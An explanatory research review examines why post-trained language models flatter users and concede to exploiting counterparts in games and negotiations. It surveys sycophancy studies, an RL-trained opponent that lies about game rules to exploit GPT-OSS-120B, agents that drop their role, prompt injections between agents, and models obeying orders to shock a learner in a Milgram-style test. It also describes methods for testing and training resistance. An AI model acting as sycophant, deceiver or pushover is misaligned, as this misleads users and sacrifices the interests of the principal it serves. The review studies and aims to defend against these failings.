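The base models predicted people's choices better than the post-trained models in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons in repeated games. They also won about five times as often when both received identical prompts, so the prompt format does not explain the result. The post-trained models won more often in the first round of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, but the base models won more often from round two, once people had a history to respond to.

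Shapira and colleagues suggest that preference training shifts models towards behaviour that people approve of. In theory, a model optimised for a reward while staying close to its base version gives each response a probability proportional to:

base model's probability × exp(reward ÷ *β*)

A smaller *β* lets the reward shift the model further from the base model. Suppose the base model retaliates 40% of the time and cooperates 60% of the time. If cooperation earns 1 more unit of reward than retaliation and *β* is 0.5, the odds of cooperation grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the probability of retaliation falls to about 8%.

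This could explain passive compliance if the training rewarded cooperation with an exploiter, but the study did not measure the rewards. Its results for one-shot games also do not fit that explanation neatly, because the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, which in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is defection. "Normative" in the title thus covers both socially approved conduct and self-interested equilibrium play, which conflict in that game.

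The correlations measure whether a model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices, not how cooperative the model is. Suppose one model gives cooperation a probability of 60% after a friendly move and 20% after a betrayal, and another gives 90% and 70%. Their correlations with the same human decisions would be identical, though the second would be much easier to exploit if it played that way. A low correlation is just as ambiguous, since a model that never cooperated again after a single betrayal would also predict forgiving people badly. The base models' advantage was smallest in the repeated matrix games, with a median of 0.04 to 0.11 depending on model size, compared with 0.22 to 0.36 in bargaining.

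In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across a far larger set of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Instruction-tuned models predicted people's responses slightly worse than their base versions, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. The gap grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. However, a model fine-tuned on human choices predicted responses better, even in new tasks. The training target therefore matters more than further training itself. Most of these experiments did not involve exploitation, so they cannot show whether the less human-like models were more passive.

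### Checkpoints against an exploiter

A direct test of the second claim would have checkpoints from one lineage play against opponents that exploit cooperation. Nemotron-Cascade is a convenient candidate because all seven of its checkpoints are public. Each checkpoint would play the Prisoner's Dilemma under neutral labels against a constant defector, an extortioner, a generous partner and an opponent that learns to exploit that checkpoint. This last opponent would need to start afresh with each checkpoint and get the same amount of practice. Otherwise, a checkpoint could look more exploitable only because its opponent had trained for longer.

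A base model needs a prompt that leads it to give a valid answer. In the prediction study, base models put about 90% of their probability on valid answers when the prompt ended with a partly completed structured answer, and less than 10% when the ending was unstructured. The tester should use the same structured ending for every checkpoint and leave out sample games, because the model could copy the rate of cooperation in them.

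Each checkpoint should also play a game in which one move gives both players a higher payoff, whatever the other player chooses. A checkpoint that picks this move only half the time isn't responding to the payoffs, so a 50% cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is little evidence of its willingness to cooperate. Swapping the order of the options between matches would show whether a checkpoint always picks the first one.

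Before running full matches, the tester could then compare responses to records that differ only in the opponent's last move. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that each checkpoint cooperates at the same rate after any defection by its opponent.

| Checkpoint | Cooperates after mutual cooperation | Cooperates after betrayal | Conditional cooperation drop | Points per round against a constant defector |
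|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, choosing at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tuned, passive | 90% | 85% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Tuned, reciprocating | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The passive version's cooperation after betrayal and its score show that it is easier to exploit than the base model. Its drop in cooperation is slightly larger, so a tester who looked only at that measure would conclude that tuning had made the model more responsive. The base model never had a habit of retaliation, so training would not have removed one here.

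To help identify the cause, the tester could add a control by fine-tuning the same base model on examples that teach it only to answer in the required format, such as simple sums. If that version played like the ordinary fine-tuned model, learning to give a usable answer would explain the change better than learning to be helpful.

The experiment would then need many more lineages. In *Coopshift*, the extra effect of a longer history after fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points across lineages, but usually less than 3 across repeated runs of the same lineage. Rerunning the seven lineages would therefore add little precision. Halving the uncertainty would take about 28 lineages in total.

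## Helpfulness training and sycophancy as explanations

Playing checkpoints against exploiters could show when in training passive compliance appears, but not what the model learned then. The usual suggestion is that the model learned to please people. Anthropic suspected that training for helpfulness caused some of Project Vend's losses, and Albayaydh and Zhao raised sycophancy as a possible cause of early concessions.

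The argument has four steps. People who rate a model's answers prefer agreeable ones. The reward model, which is trained to predict those ratings, gives agreement a higher score. Training the language model to raise that score makes it agree more. Finally, the language model treats a counterpart the way it has learned to treat a user. The first three steps would explain sycophancy, but explaining passive compliance also requires the fourth, which has the weakest evidence.

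### Do raters prefer agreement?

Perez and colleagues (2022) found that language models tended to agree with opinions their users had stated. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the pretrained models already did this, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor reduced it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. In the preference data, they found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

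Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it is not necessarily a preference for sycophancy. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade three sets of human preference data. It judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of the examples checked. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer.

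| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, where the difference was +14.5 points for valid factual claims and +3.4 for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. It doesn't fit Chatbot Arena, where the difference was +14.2 for the valid factual claims and +23.4, the highest of any category, for the invalid moral or personal ones. In Community Alignment, the preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims was slightly negative, at −2.3.

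Chatbot Arena users compare and vote on answers in their own conversations. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that this produces more sycophantic data, because a person with a mistaken belief tends to prefer the answer that agrees with it. The Chatbot Arena figures are consistent with this, but the datasets also differ in users, models and instructions. The first step of the argument therefore holds in some datasets, and the effect is usually small.

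### How training enlarges a small preference

A small preference can still have a large effect. Reward models commonly assume that

probability of preferring answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's false claim over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Idealised preference training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e raised to the gap times the strength of optimisation, or 1.5 raised to that strength. The strength is 1 ÷ *β* in the formula given earlier for preference training. The table starts with a base model that agrees with the false claim 20% of the time.

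| Strength of optimisation | Agreement if raters favour it 60% of the time | Agreement if raters favour correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

A mild preference can make a model agree almost always or almost never, depending on whether it favours agreement or correction. The result also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. A model that initially agreed with the claim only 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 1% of the time at strength 5. The example gives every agreeing answer the same reward. If rewards varied, a few agreeing answers with very high scores could make up most of the output under strong optimisation, even if correction scored better on average.

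To test whether real reward models favor agreement or correction, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

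The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more samples made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Reward models therefore learn to favour agreement on some questions, and optimisation strengthens whichever preference they have. The reward favoured correction on most of these prompts, but a model trained by reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned version it was compared with.

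Developers sometimes replace human raters with a model that scores answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way, with criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the criteria played down the same values. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

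The best-known case in a public product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes the updated model as so flattering that it was unreliable. OpenAI said the update had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it. This account supports the first three steps, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the new reward contributed.

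### Sycophancy before preference training

If raters alone explained sycophancy, it should appear only after preference training. Yao and colleagues tested this with 13 checkpoints from five lineages of open models. They inserted a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how much the claim changed the model's probabilities.

Their measure separates the influence of a claim from the model's confidence. The "gap" is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the model's own answer to that of the suggested one, and the "push" is how much the claim reduces that gap. If a model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 10%, the gap is ln 8, or about 2.1, and a push of 1.5 leaves its answer unchanged. If a second model gives them 60% and 20%, the gap is about 1.1, and the same push changes its answer. The first model looks less sycophantic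 because its answer didn't change, though the claim influenced both equally.

Every base model already moved towards the claims, generally further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation. This resembles anchoring in price negotiation, which doesn't depend on a wish to please anyone.

When the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave up more of them than its base model did. When the user instead named a different answer, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence changed 12% to 52% of answers when it came before the question.

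In the Tülu 3 lineage, this tendency to give in was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation reduced it. *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, which abandoned 2% of its correct answers as a base model, 63% after supervised fine-tuning and 56% after preference training. The larger Gemma 2 9B already abandoned 58% as a base model, so fine-tuning did not create the behaviour there. Its rate was 59% after fine-tuning and 55% after preference training.

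The two teams also got different results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Sun and colleagues report that it abandoned 48% of its correct answers, while Yao and colleagues found a rate of 20% or less at every level of confidence. Both teams used the same objection and drew on the same benchmark, so the gap may come from how each got a base model to hold a conversation. Both still found that the instruction-tuned version abandoned correct answers more often than the base version.

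A model can learn to give in from example conversations, before anybody rates its answers. If the assistant in those examples accepts corrections that happen to be right, the model may learn to accept corrections in general. For a negotiator, the most relevant case is an objection with no reason given. A buyer who says only "that's too much" gives the seller no more information than a user who says "I don't think that's right" gives an assistant.

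### From the user to the counterpart

A sycophantic model concedes too much to its user, whereas an exploited agent concedes too much to someone else at its user's expense. The same training could cause both if the model learned to please whoever it is talking to. If the model instead learned to please its user, the training might make it a tougher negotiator.

One sycophancy test uses posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", in which people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The test uses only posts where human readers blamed the writer, so a model that sides with the writer does so at the expense of the other person in the quarrel.

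Sun and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models validated the writer's feelings about 50% of the time, compared with 4% for the base version of Gemma 2 9B and 7% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. But after tuning, the rate of uncritically accepting the writer's framing fell from 35% to 24% for Gemma and rose only from 34% to 36% for Llama. The test can't show whether a model accommodates the person it serves or whoever it is talking to, because the writer is both.

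Sun and colleagues tested whether sycophancy attaches to a particular person by training two Gemma models on conversations in which the label "John" replaced the usual "user". The models were about as sycophantic when other names replaced "John". The researchers also found internal features that respond to signs that the text is addressing someone, such as a conversational instruction. Strengthening one of these features in the standard instruction-tuned Gemma raised the model's acceptance of the writer's framing from 24% to 37%, and weakening the feature lowered the rate to 14%. Similar changes in base models rarely had the intended effect.

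These results make the fourth step more plausible. In many agent systems, the principal's instructions go in a system prompt and the counterpart's messages arrive where a user's normally would, so a habit of pleasing whoever writes there would benefit the counterpart. But every name in the John experiment stood for the user, and none belonged to a party whose interests conflicted with the user's. A direct test would keep the principal's instructions and the counterpart's offers the same and change only which of the two appears in the user's position.

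In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tried something similar with factual questions. They chose 400 questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly with high confidence, then showed it arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the model adopted that answer, depending on where in the conversation the arguments appeared.

| Where the arguments appeared | Persuasive arguments | Deliberately weak arguments |
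|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 75.8% | 30.3% |
| The model's own earlier messages | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| The output of a tool | 98.0% | 99.8% |

When the model sided with other agents, the person who asked the question got a wrong answer, so going along with one party does harm another. But the model yielded least when the arguments came in the user's message. If it were especially eager to please the user, it should have yielded most there. It may have trusted tool outputs as data and its own earlier messages as conclusions it had already reached.

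Base models from four families yielded to other models at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions did in 10 of 12 comparisons. This fits the finding by Yao and colleagues that base models already defer to claims in a prompt. Yielding in this way still differs from passive compliance, because the other models gained nothing by persuading the model that yielded, and three sources that agree can be reasonable evidence.

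### Agents that echo their counterpart

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce had customer and seller agents negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and supplies, each with private instructions to maximise its own score. An agent echoes when it drops its role and takes on its partner's. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

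A language model checked the completed conversations for such lapses and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on the product, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 17% when buying supplies to 58% when buying cars. Lapses typically began around the eighth turn. About 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, so the problem did not show up in the completion rate.

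Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training models to serve people may cause echoing, but they did not test this. Customer agents echoed more often than sellers, although the comparison covered 22 customer configurations and only three seller configurations. Models have probably had more practice at serving customers than at acting as customers, so a customer agent that slips may be reverting to the service role. When agents had to state their role in every reply, echoing fell to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested. Stating the role doesn't remove an incentive to please the other side, so the drop suggests that much of the echoing came from agents forgetting their role.

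Echoing differs from passive compliance. An agent could keep to its role perfectly and still accept one bad offer after another. The sellers in this experiment were not designed to exploit the customers, and the researchers counted how often agents lapsed from their roles but did not check whether each lapse cost money.

None of these studies measures sycophancy and exploitability in the same models. Comparisons across studies suggest that these failings can occur separately. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abandoned 72% of its correct answers in Sun and colleagues' test, and in the SODE games it cooperated more after betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Yet it echoed in only 11.5% of negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest echoing rate but rarely accepted loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment. These comparisons cover only two models, tested under different prompts, so they don't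 rule out a link.

A proper study would measure how often each model drops a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason, and how much it concedes to a buyer that never changes its offer. With 25 models, the correlation between the two measures would have to be about 0.4 or higher to be significant at the usual 5% level. Weak models might do badly on both tests for unrelated reasons, so the study should also control for general ability. A more informative test would change one model's sycophancy, for example by weakening the internal features that Sun and colleagues found, and check whether that model then bargains harder.

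### Obedience at someone else's expense

In 2026, researchers tested 11 open models in a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells the participant to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. The model chose whether to press each of 12 buttons, while scripted programs played the experimenter and the learner. If the model refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times in all. The researchers ran 30 trials per model in each of eight conditions.

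Most models reached or came close to the final shock in at least some conditions, often after objecting. Kimi-K2.5 never reached it, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so in only one trial. The models that continued were obeying the party that instructed them, to the learner's detriment. An exploited agent instead gives in to an outsider, against the interests of the party that instructed it. The experiment is therefore evidence that models can give in to repeated pressure, but not that they give in to counterparts.

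The required output format affected how obedient the models seemed. Each reply had to begin with PRESSED or REFUSE, and the program discarded any other reply and asked again. A model that refused in its own words could therefore press the button on the second attempt. For every 100 valid refusals, gpt-oss-120b gave between 179 and 755 invalid replies, depending on the condition. The researchers believe most of these were refusals but did not verify this.

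A negotiation test can make the same mistake. If an agent writes "I won't go any lower" and the program keeps asking until it receives a price, the record will show a concession the agent first refused to make. The tester should save every invalid reply and report how many came before each recorded concession.

The models' behavior also depended on how much of their own history they could see. When the program removed their earlier comments and left only their choices, they gave the final shock in an average of 10.7 trials out of 30, compared with 7.5 when the comments stayed. In some conditions the program also inserted button presses that the models had not chosen, and their first refusals came about one and a half buttons later, though the procedure accounts for about one button of that delay. The researchers suggest that models tend to continue the pattern of their previous actions, but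 they did not test whether any of these differences were statistically significant.

### The developers' written rules

Developers now publish rules that treat sycophancy and deference to outsiders separately. In the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. The document also ranks instructions by source, and those in quoted text or tool outputs have no authority by default.

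Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, also warns against sycophancy and covers negotiation. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it and its users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information, not commands. When negotiating for someone, it should be honest and considerate to the other party without representing that party's interests. It may become suspicious of an agent that proves hostile.

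Under these rules, an agent that keeps conceding because its counterpart tells it to has failed its principal. But in many tests, the counterpart's messages arrive in the user's place and nothing in the prompt explains who is speaking, so the model has some reason to treat the counterpart as a principal. A tester should state whom the agent represents and label the counterpart's messages, because otherwise apparent passivity may be a correct response to a misleading prompt.

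### Telling the explanations apart

Passive compliance could have causes other than sycophancy. A model may have learned cooperative habits from human writing, planned badly, treated the counterpart's messages as instructions, or repeated its own earlier moves. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model. In each test below, the counterpart's offers or moves follow the same fixed schedule, and only the feature in the second column changes.

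| Explanation | What the tester changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The counterpart sounds pleased or disappointed | The agent concedes more to disappointment |
| Cooperative text in pretraining | The base model plays in place of the tuned one | The base model concedes at least as much |
| Short-sighted planning | The prompt lists the total payoff from each course of action | The agent stops making losing concessions |
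| Messages taken as instructions | The offer is an order, a polite statement or a bare number | The agent concedes most to the order |
| Continuing a pattern | The record shows the agent's own past moves as firm | The agent stays firm |

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of messages in TERMS-Bench is the closest existing test of the sycophancy prediction. Hints about the counterpart's stance had too small an effect to explain the worst results. The messages contained pressure as well as warmth, so sycophancy may account for only part of that effect.

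Pretraining is a good explanation for why instruction-tuned models defer to claims in the prompt, since base models do too. It is a weaker explanation for why they abandon an answer when a user objects without giving a reason, since they do this more often than base models. Neither result shows how base models would respond to someone trying to exploit them.

Poor planning could explain only some of these behaviors. A short-sighted player defects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so short-sightedness can't explain why a model keeps cooperating with a constant defector. It could explain why a seller cuts its price to close a deal quickly. It does not explain echoing well, because reasoning models echoed in about 33% of conversations at low, medium and high reasoning effort, compared with 38% without reasoning.

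Models sometimes mistake another party's text for an instruction, as the prompt injections in Magentic Marketplace showed. Kumarappan and Mujoo's results suggest that messages can also influence models in other ways, because their model yielded more to tool outputs than to the user, whose messages normally carry instructions. However, the wrong answers in their study were assertions, while a counterpart that writes "lower your price to $225,000" is giving an order. Presenting the same price as a bare number would show how much of the concession depends on the wording of the order.

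## Training and prompting models to resist exploitation

Developers can try to make a model harder to exploit without knowing why it gives in, as long as they can test whether the change worked. An opponent trained against one frozen model and rewarded only for its own points is a harder test than a fixed program.

### An opponent that learns to cheat

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained such an opponent from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It played ten rounds of Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players divide ten coins. In each round, both players receive a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more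 than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. After each round, the game reveals both hands and claims.

Two honest players do best if the winning hand takes all the coins. Each then averages 50 points, earning 100 in the rounds it wins and nothing in the others. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points.

The learner used ordinary reinforcement learning. It played many games against the frozen target, compared each result with the average for games that started from the same random seed, and became more likely to repeat what it had done in the above-average games. After about 50 training steps, it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the gap between their scores then widened. Piche and colleagues averaged this result over three runs. In a single run against GPT-5 Nano, the learner began to exploit the target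 after about 150 steps.

One of the learner's tricks was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. If GPT-OSS-120B then asked for no coins, it gave up 100 points so that the learner could gain 10. In one published exchange, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was lying.

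Both targets are reasoning models, so exploitability isn't confined to models that answer immediately. But both ran at low reasoning effort, and they might have detected the lie with more reasoning. A successful lie also doesn't establish passive compliance, because the reward curves don't show whether the target kept conceding after the game had revealed the cheating. A tester could check this by comparing the target's claims in the first round with its claims after being cheated.

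### Greedy agents and defenceless ones

Piche and colleagues also trained models by having them play copies of themselves. The games were Trust-and-Split, the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with its moves renamed A and B, and a game in which players divide several kinds of item without exchanging messages. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands but then claimed every coin.

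Some agents instead received the sum of both players' points as their reward. They learned to cooperate almost perfectly, but had no defence against a greedy opponent. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split, with the agent's score first. The last row shows Advantage Alignment, the remedy Piche and colleagues propose.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With an agent trained on shared rewards | With a greedy agent |
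|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shared rewards | 49.9, 49.9 | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Greedy (ordinary training) | 27.5, 27.5 | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6, 41.6 | 44.9, 37.1 | 26.2, 30.0 |

The agents trained on shared rewards earned 10 points a round less against a greedy opponent than another greedy agent would have. A developer who rewards an agent for joint results without including hostile partners in training risks creating this weakness.

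These scores also show a limit of exploitability as a measure. The greedy agent gained 0.7 points over mutual cooperation, while its victim lost 32.4. The greedy agent gained so little because cooperation would already have given it the coins worth most to it, and the extra coins it took were worth only 1 point each. Testers therefore need to report the model's loss alongside the exploiter's gain.

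### How Advantage Alignment works

In reinforcement learning, the advantage of a move measures how much better the results were than average after the agent made it. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment adds a term that depends on the opponent's advantage, *B*, and on the agent's own advantages, *A*, in earlier rounds:

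weight on the move in round *t* = *A*ₜ + *βγB*ₜ(*γA*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …)

Here *β* sets the strength of the added term, and *γ*, which is slightly below 1, makes older rounds count for less. Setting *β* to zero gives ordinary training.

Suppose the opponent has just exploited the agent, so the agent's advantage in the previous round was −2. The agent now cooperates, which has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the opponent. With *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.9, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × (0.9 × −2) = −0.81. It is negative because the move helps an opponent that has exploited the agent. The table compares this case with one in which the previous round went well, using invented advantages for both.

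| Agent's previous advantage | Ordinary weight on cooperating | Added term | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.5 | −0.81 | −1.31 |
| +2 | −0.5 | +0.81 | +0.31 |

Ordinary training discourages cooperation after both a loss and a good round. Advantage Alignment adds a term that discourages cooperation more strongly after a loss and encourages it after a good round, so the agent learns to reciprocate. A move that hurts the opponent has a negative *B*, which reverses the sign of the added term, so training favours retaliation after a loss.

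If *β* is too large, the added term can outweigh the agent's own score. The term is positive when the agent's past advantage and the opponent's advantage are both negative, so an agent can increase it by doing badly itself. Piche and colleagues observed this and chose the smallest *β* that reliably kept training from producing greedy agents, which was 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in the silent game and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

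The agent also played earlier versions of itself in about half of the training games. Removing these older opponents made agents greedy in the silent game but made little difference in Trust-and-Split. Agents trained without the added term (*β* = 0) became greedy in every run, even with older opponents.

### What the trained agents resisted

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents trained with Advantage Alignment played much like tit-for-tat. They cooperated with one another and with a constant cooperator, and lost only the first round to a constant defector. They were slightly exploitable in the other two games. In the silent game, they averaged 82.0 points a round against a greedy program that averaged 86.5. An unconditional cooperator would have averaged 68.3 against the same program, which would have averaged 141.7.

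They also took advantage of others. In the silent game, they earned 134 points to an unconditional cooperator's 102.7, and in Trust-and-Split they outscored trained cooperators by about 8 points. A model that resists exploitation may still exploit a partner that never retaliates.

Piche and colleagues then froze the finished agents and trained new learners against them. In results averaged over eight runs, the learners came to cooperate, because that was their best reply to an agent that punished greed and returned cooperation. This is better evidence of resistance to exploitation than a match against a fixed defector, since the learners were free to search for a weakness. However, they all used the same ordinary training method, and another method might find a weakness they missed.

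The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B also favours the trained agents, because they had practised the games for hundreds of training steps and GPT-OSS-120B had not. A fairer test would expose the trained agents to a learner in an unfamiliar game, or compare them with a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had also practised.

Training sometimes failed. In Trust-and-Split, two of eight runs ended with greedy agents. If those two earned 27.5 points a round with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46, given the overall average of 41.6. Piche and colleagues also applied the same settings to Olmo 3 7B, and all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps, with the model producing malformed output. They had not adjusted the settings for Olmo, so the failure is evidence against using the method unchanged on a new model more than against the method itself.

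Prompting takes far fewer resources than training. Piche and colleagues told a model without the additional training to play tit-for-tat, and defined cooperation and defection for each game. The model largely followed the rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it cooperated less reliably than the trained agents in the other two games, where it had to compare values or judge whether a message was honest. A larger model might do better with the same instructions.

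### When the target is still learning

Unlike a frozen model, an agent that keeps learning from its interactions can acquire new weaknesses, and an opponent can deliberately encourage this. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to influence how a second copy learned.

The second copy updated after every twenty-round game and treated its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The first, called the shaper, updated only after a series of five games. Its reward therefore covered several updates to its opponent, so it could learn to accept a lower reward in one game to make its opponent more cooperative in the next. Its prompt also included a running count of past outcomes.

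When two ordinary learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma, both ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it averaged 3.96 points and its opponent 0.10, close to what a constant defector and a constant cooperator would score against each other. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly.

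The result held for opponents that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner more of the game's history, but this alone did not produce the effect.

By the end, the victim closely fit the description of passive compliance, but it had learned this while playing against its exploiter. Training for helpfulness cannot explain the whole result, because the same instruction-tuned model learned to defect against an ordinary learner. A developer who trains an agent on its own negotiations should therefore test each new version, before using it, against an opponent that always defects.

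Shaping can also make an opponent more cooperative. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation, both players learned to cooperate, and the opponent, another copy of the same model, earned 2.86 points a round instead of 1. The outcome depended on the goal the researchers gave the shaper. They tested only this one small model, and the copies could communicate only through their moves.

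### Teaching a model what to want

Supervised fine-tuning can change an agent's goals more directly. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used it on GPT-4o, which they considered too cooperative and insensitive to payoffs. They first tested the model in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

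| Situation | GPT-4o cooperates | People cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 97% | 30% |
| After the other player cooperated | 98% | 31% |
| After the other player defected | 2% | 6% |

GPT-4o was very cooperative but not passive, since it almost never cooperated after a defection. It could still lose points by cooperating when it moved first. In one version of the game, players got 45 points each if both cooperated and 15 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 90 and the cooperator got 10. GPT-4o estimated that 63% of players would return cooperation and 32% would cooperate after a defection. By those estimates, cooperating first would earn about 32 points on average and defecting first 39, yet GPT-4o cooperated first 94% of the time.

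Whether GPT-4o retaliated also depended on the prompt. When Lu and colleagues gave it the exact instructions that the human participants had received, it kept cooperating after defections. It remained highly cooperative and adjusted poorly to the payoffs even when they told it to be self-interested or to balance self-interest with a moral rule.

For the fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues wrote example games with worked solutions. One set of solutions maximised the agent's own expected payoff. The other followed a rule based on Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act as they would want everyone to act:

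Kantian score = ½ × own payoff against expected opponents + ½ × own payoff if the opponent followed the same rule

Like people in an earlier experiment, the expected opponents cooperated 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection. The table applies both goals to the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, assuming the agent is equally likely to move first or second.

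| Rule | Against expected opponents | Against a copy | Kantian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.88 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Always cooperate | 0.92 | 3.00 | 1.96 |
| Cooperate unless the other player has defected | 1.25 | 3.00 | 2.13 |

A self-interested agent should always defect here, because that earns the most against the expected opponents. The Kantian agent should cooperate but retaliate, which scores highest of the eight rules on its objective. The moral goal therefore doesn't require passivity. But if the payoff for betraying a cooperator were high enough, two copies that cooperated first and then betrayed each other would average more than two steady cooperators, and the Kantian score could favour betrayal.

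Lu and colleagues also had the fine-tuned agents set prices repeatedly in a market with two sellers. When the prompt encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, followed by the self-interested agent and then the Kantian one. When the prompt encouraged competition, the self-interested agent set the price that theory predicts for competing sellers, and the Kantian agent set a much lower one. Low prices benefit customers but cost the seller money, even if nobody is exploiting the seller.

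Neither fine-tuned agent faced an opponent that searched for weaknesses. The training examples also described single exchanges without history, so they couldn't teach an agent when to resume cooperation after retaliating.

### Changing the rules of the interaction

An operator who can't retrain a model may be able to change the setting it works in. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models had instructions to maximise their own points and played four games in which each player is tempted to defect, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.

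The table gives the average scores, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced worse ones. Tewolde and colleagues did not run this simulation for reputation.

| Setting | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Played once, no change | 0.07 | 0.02 |
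| Repeated with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
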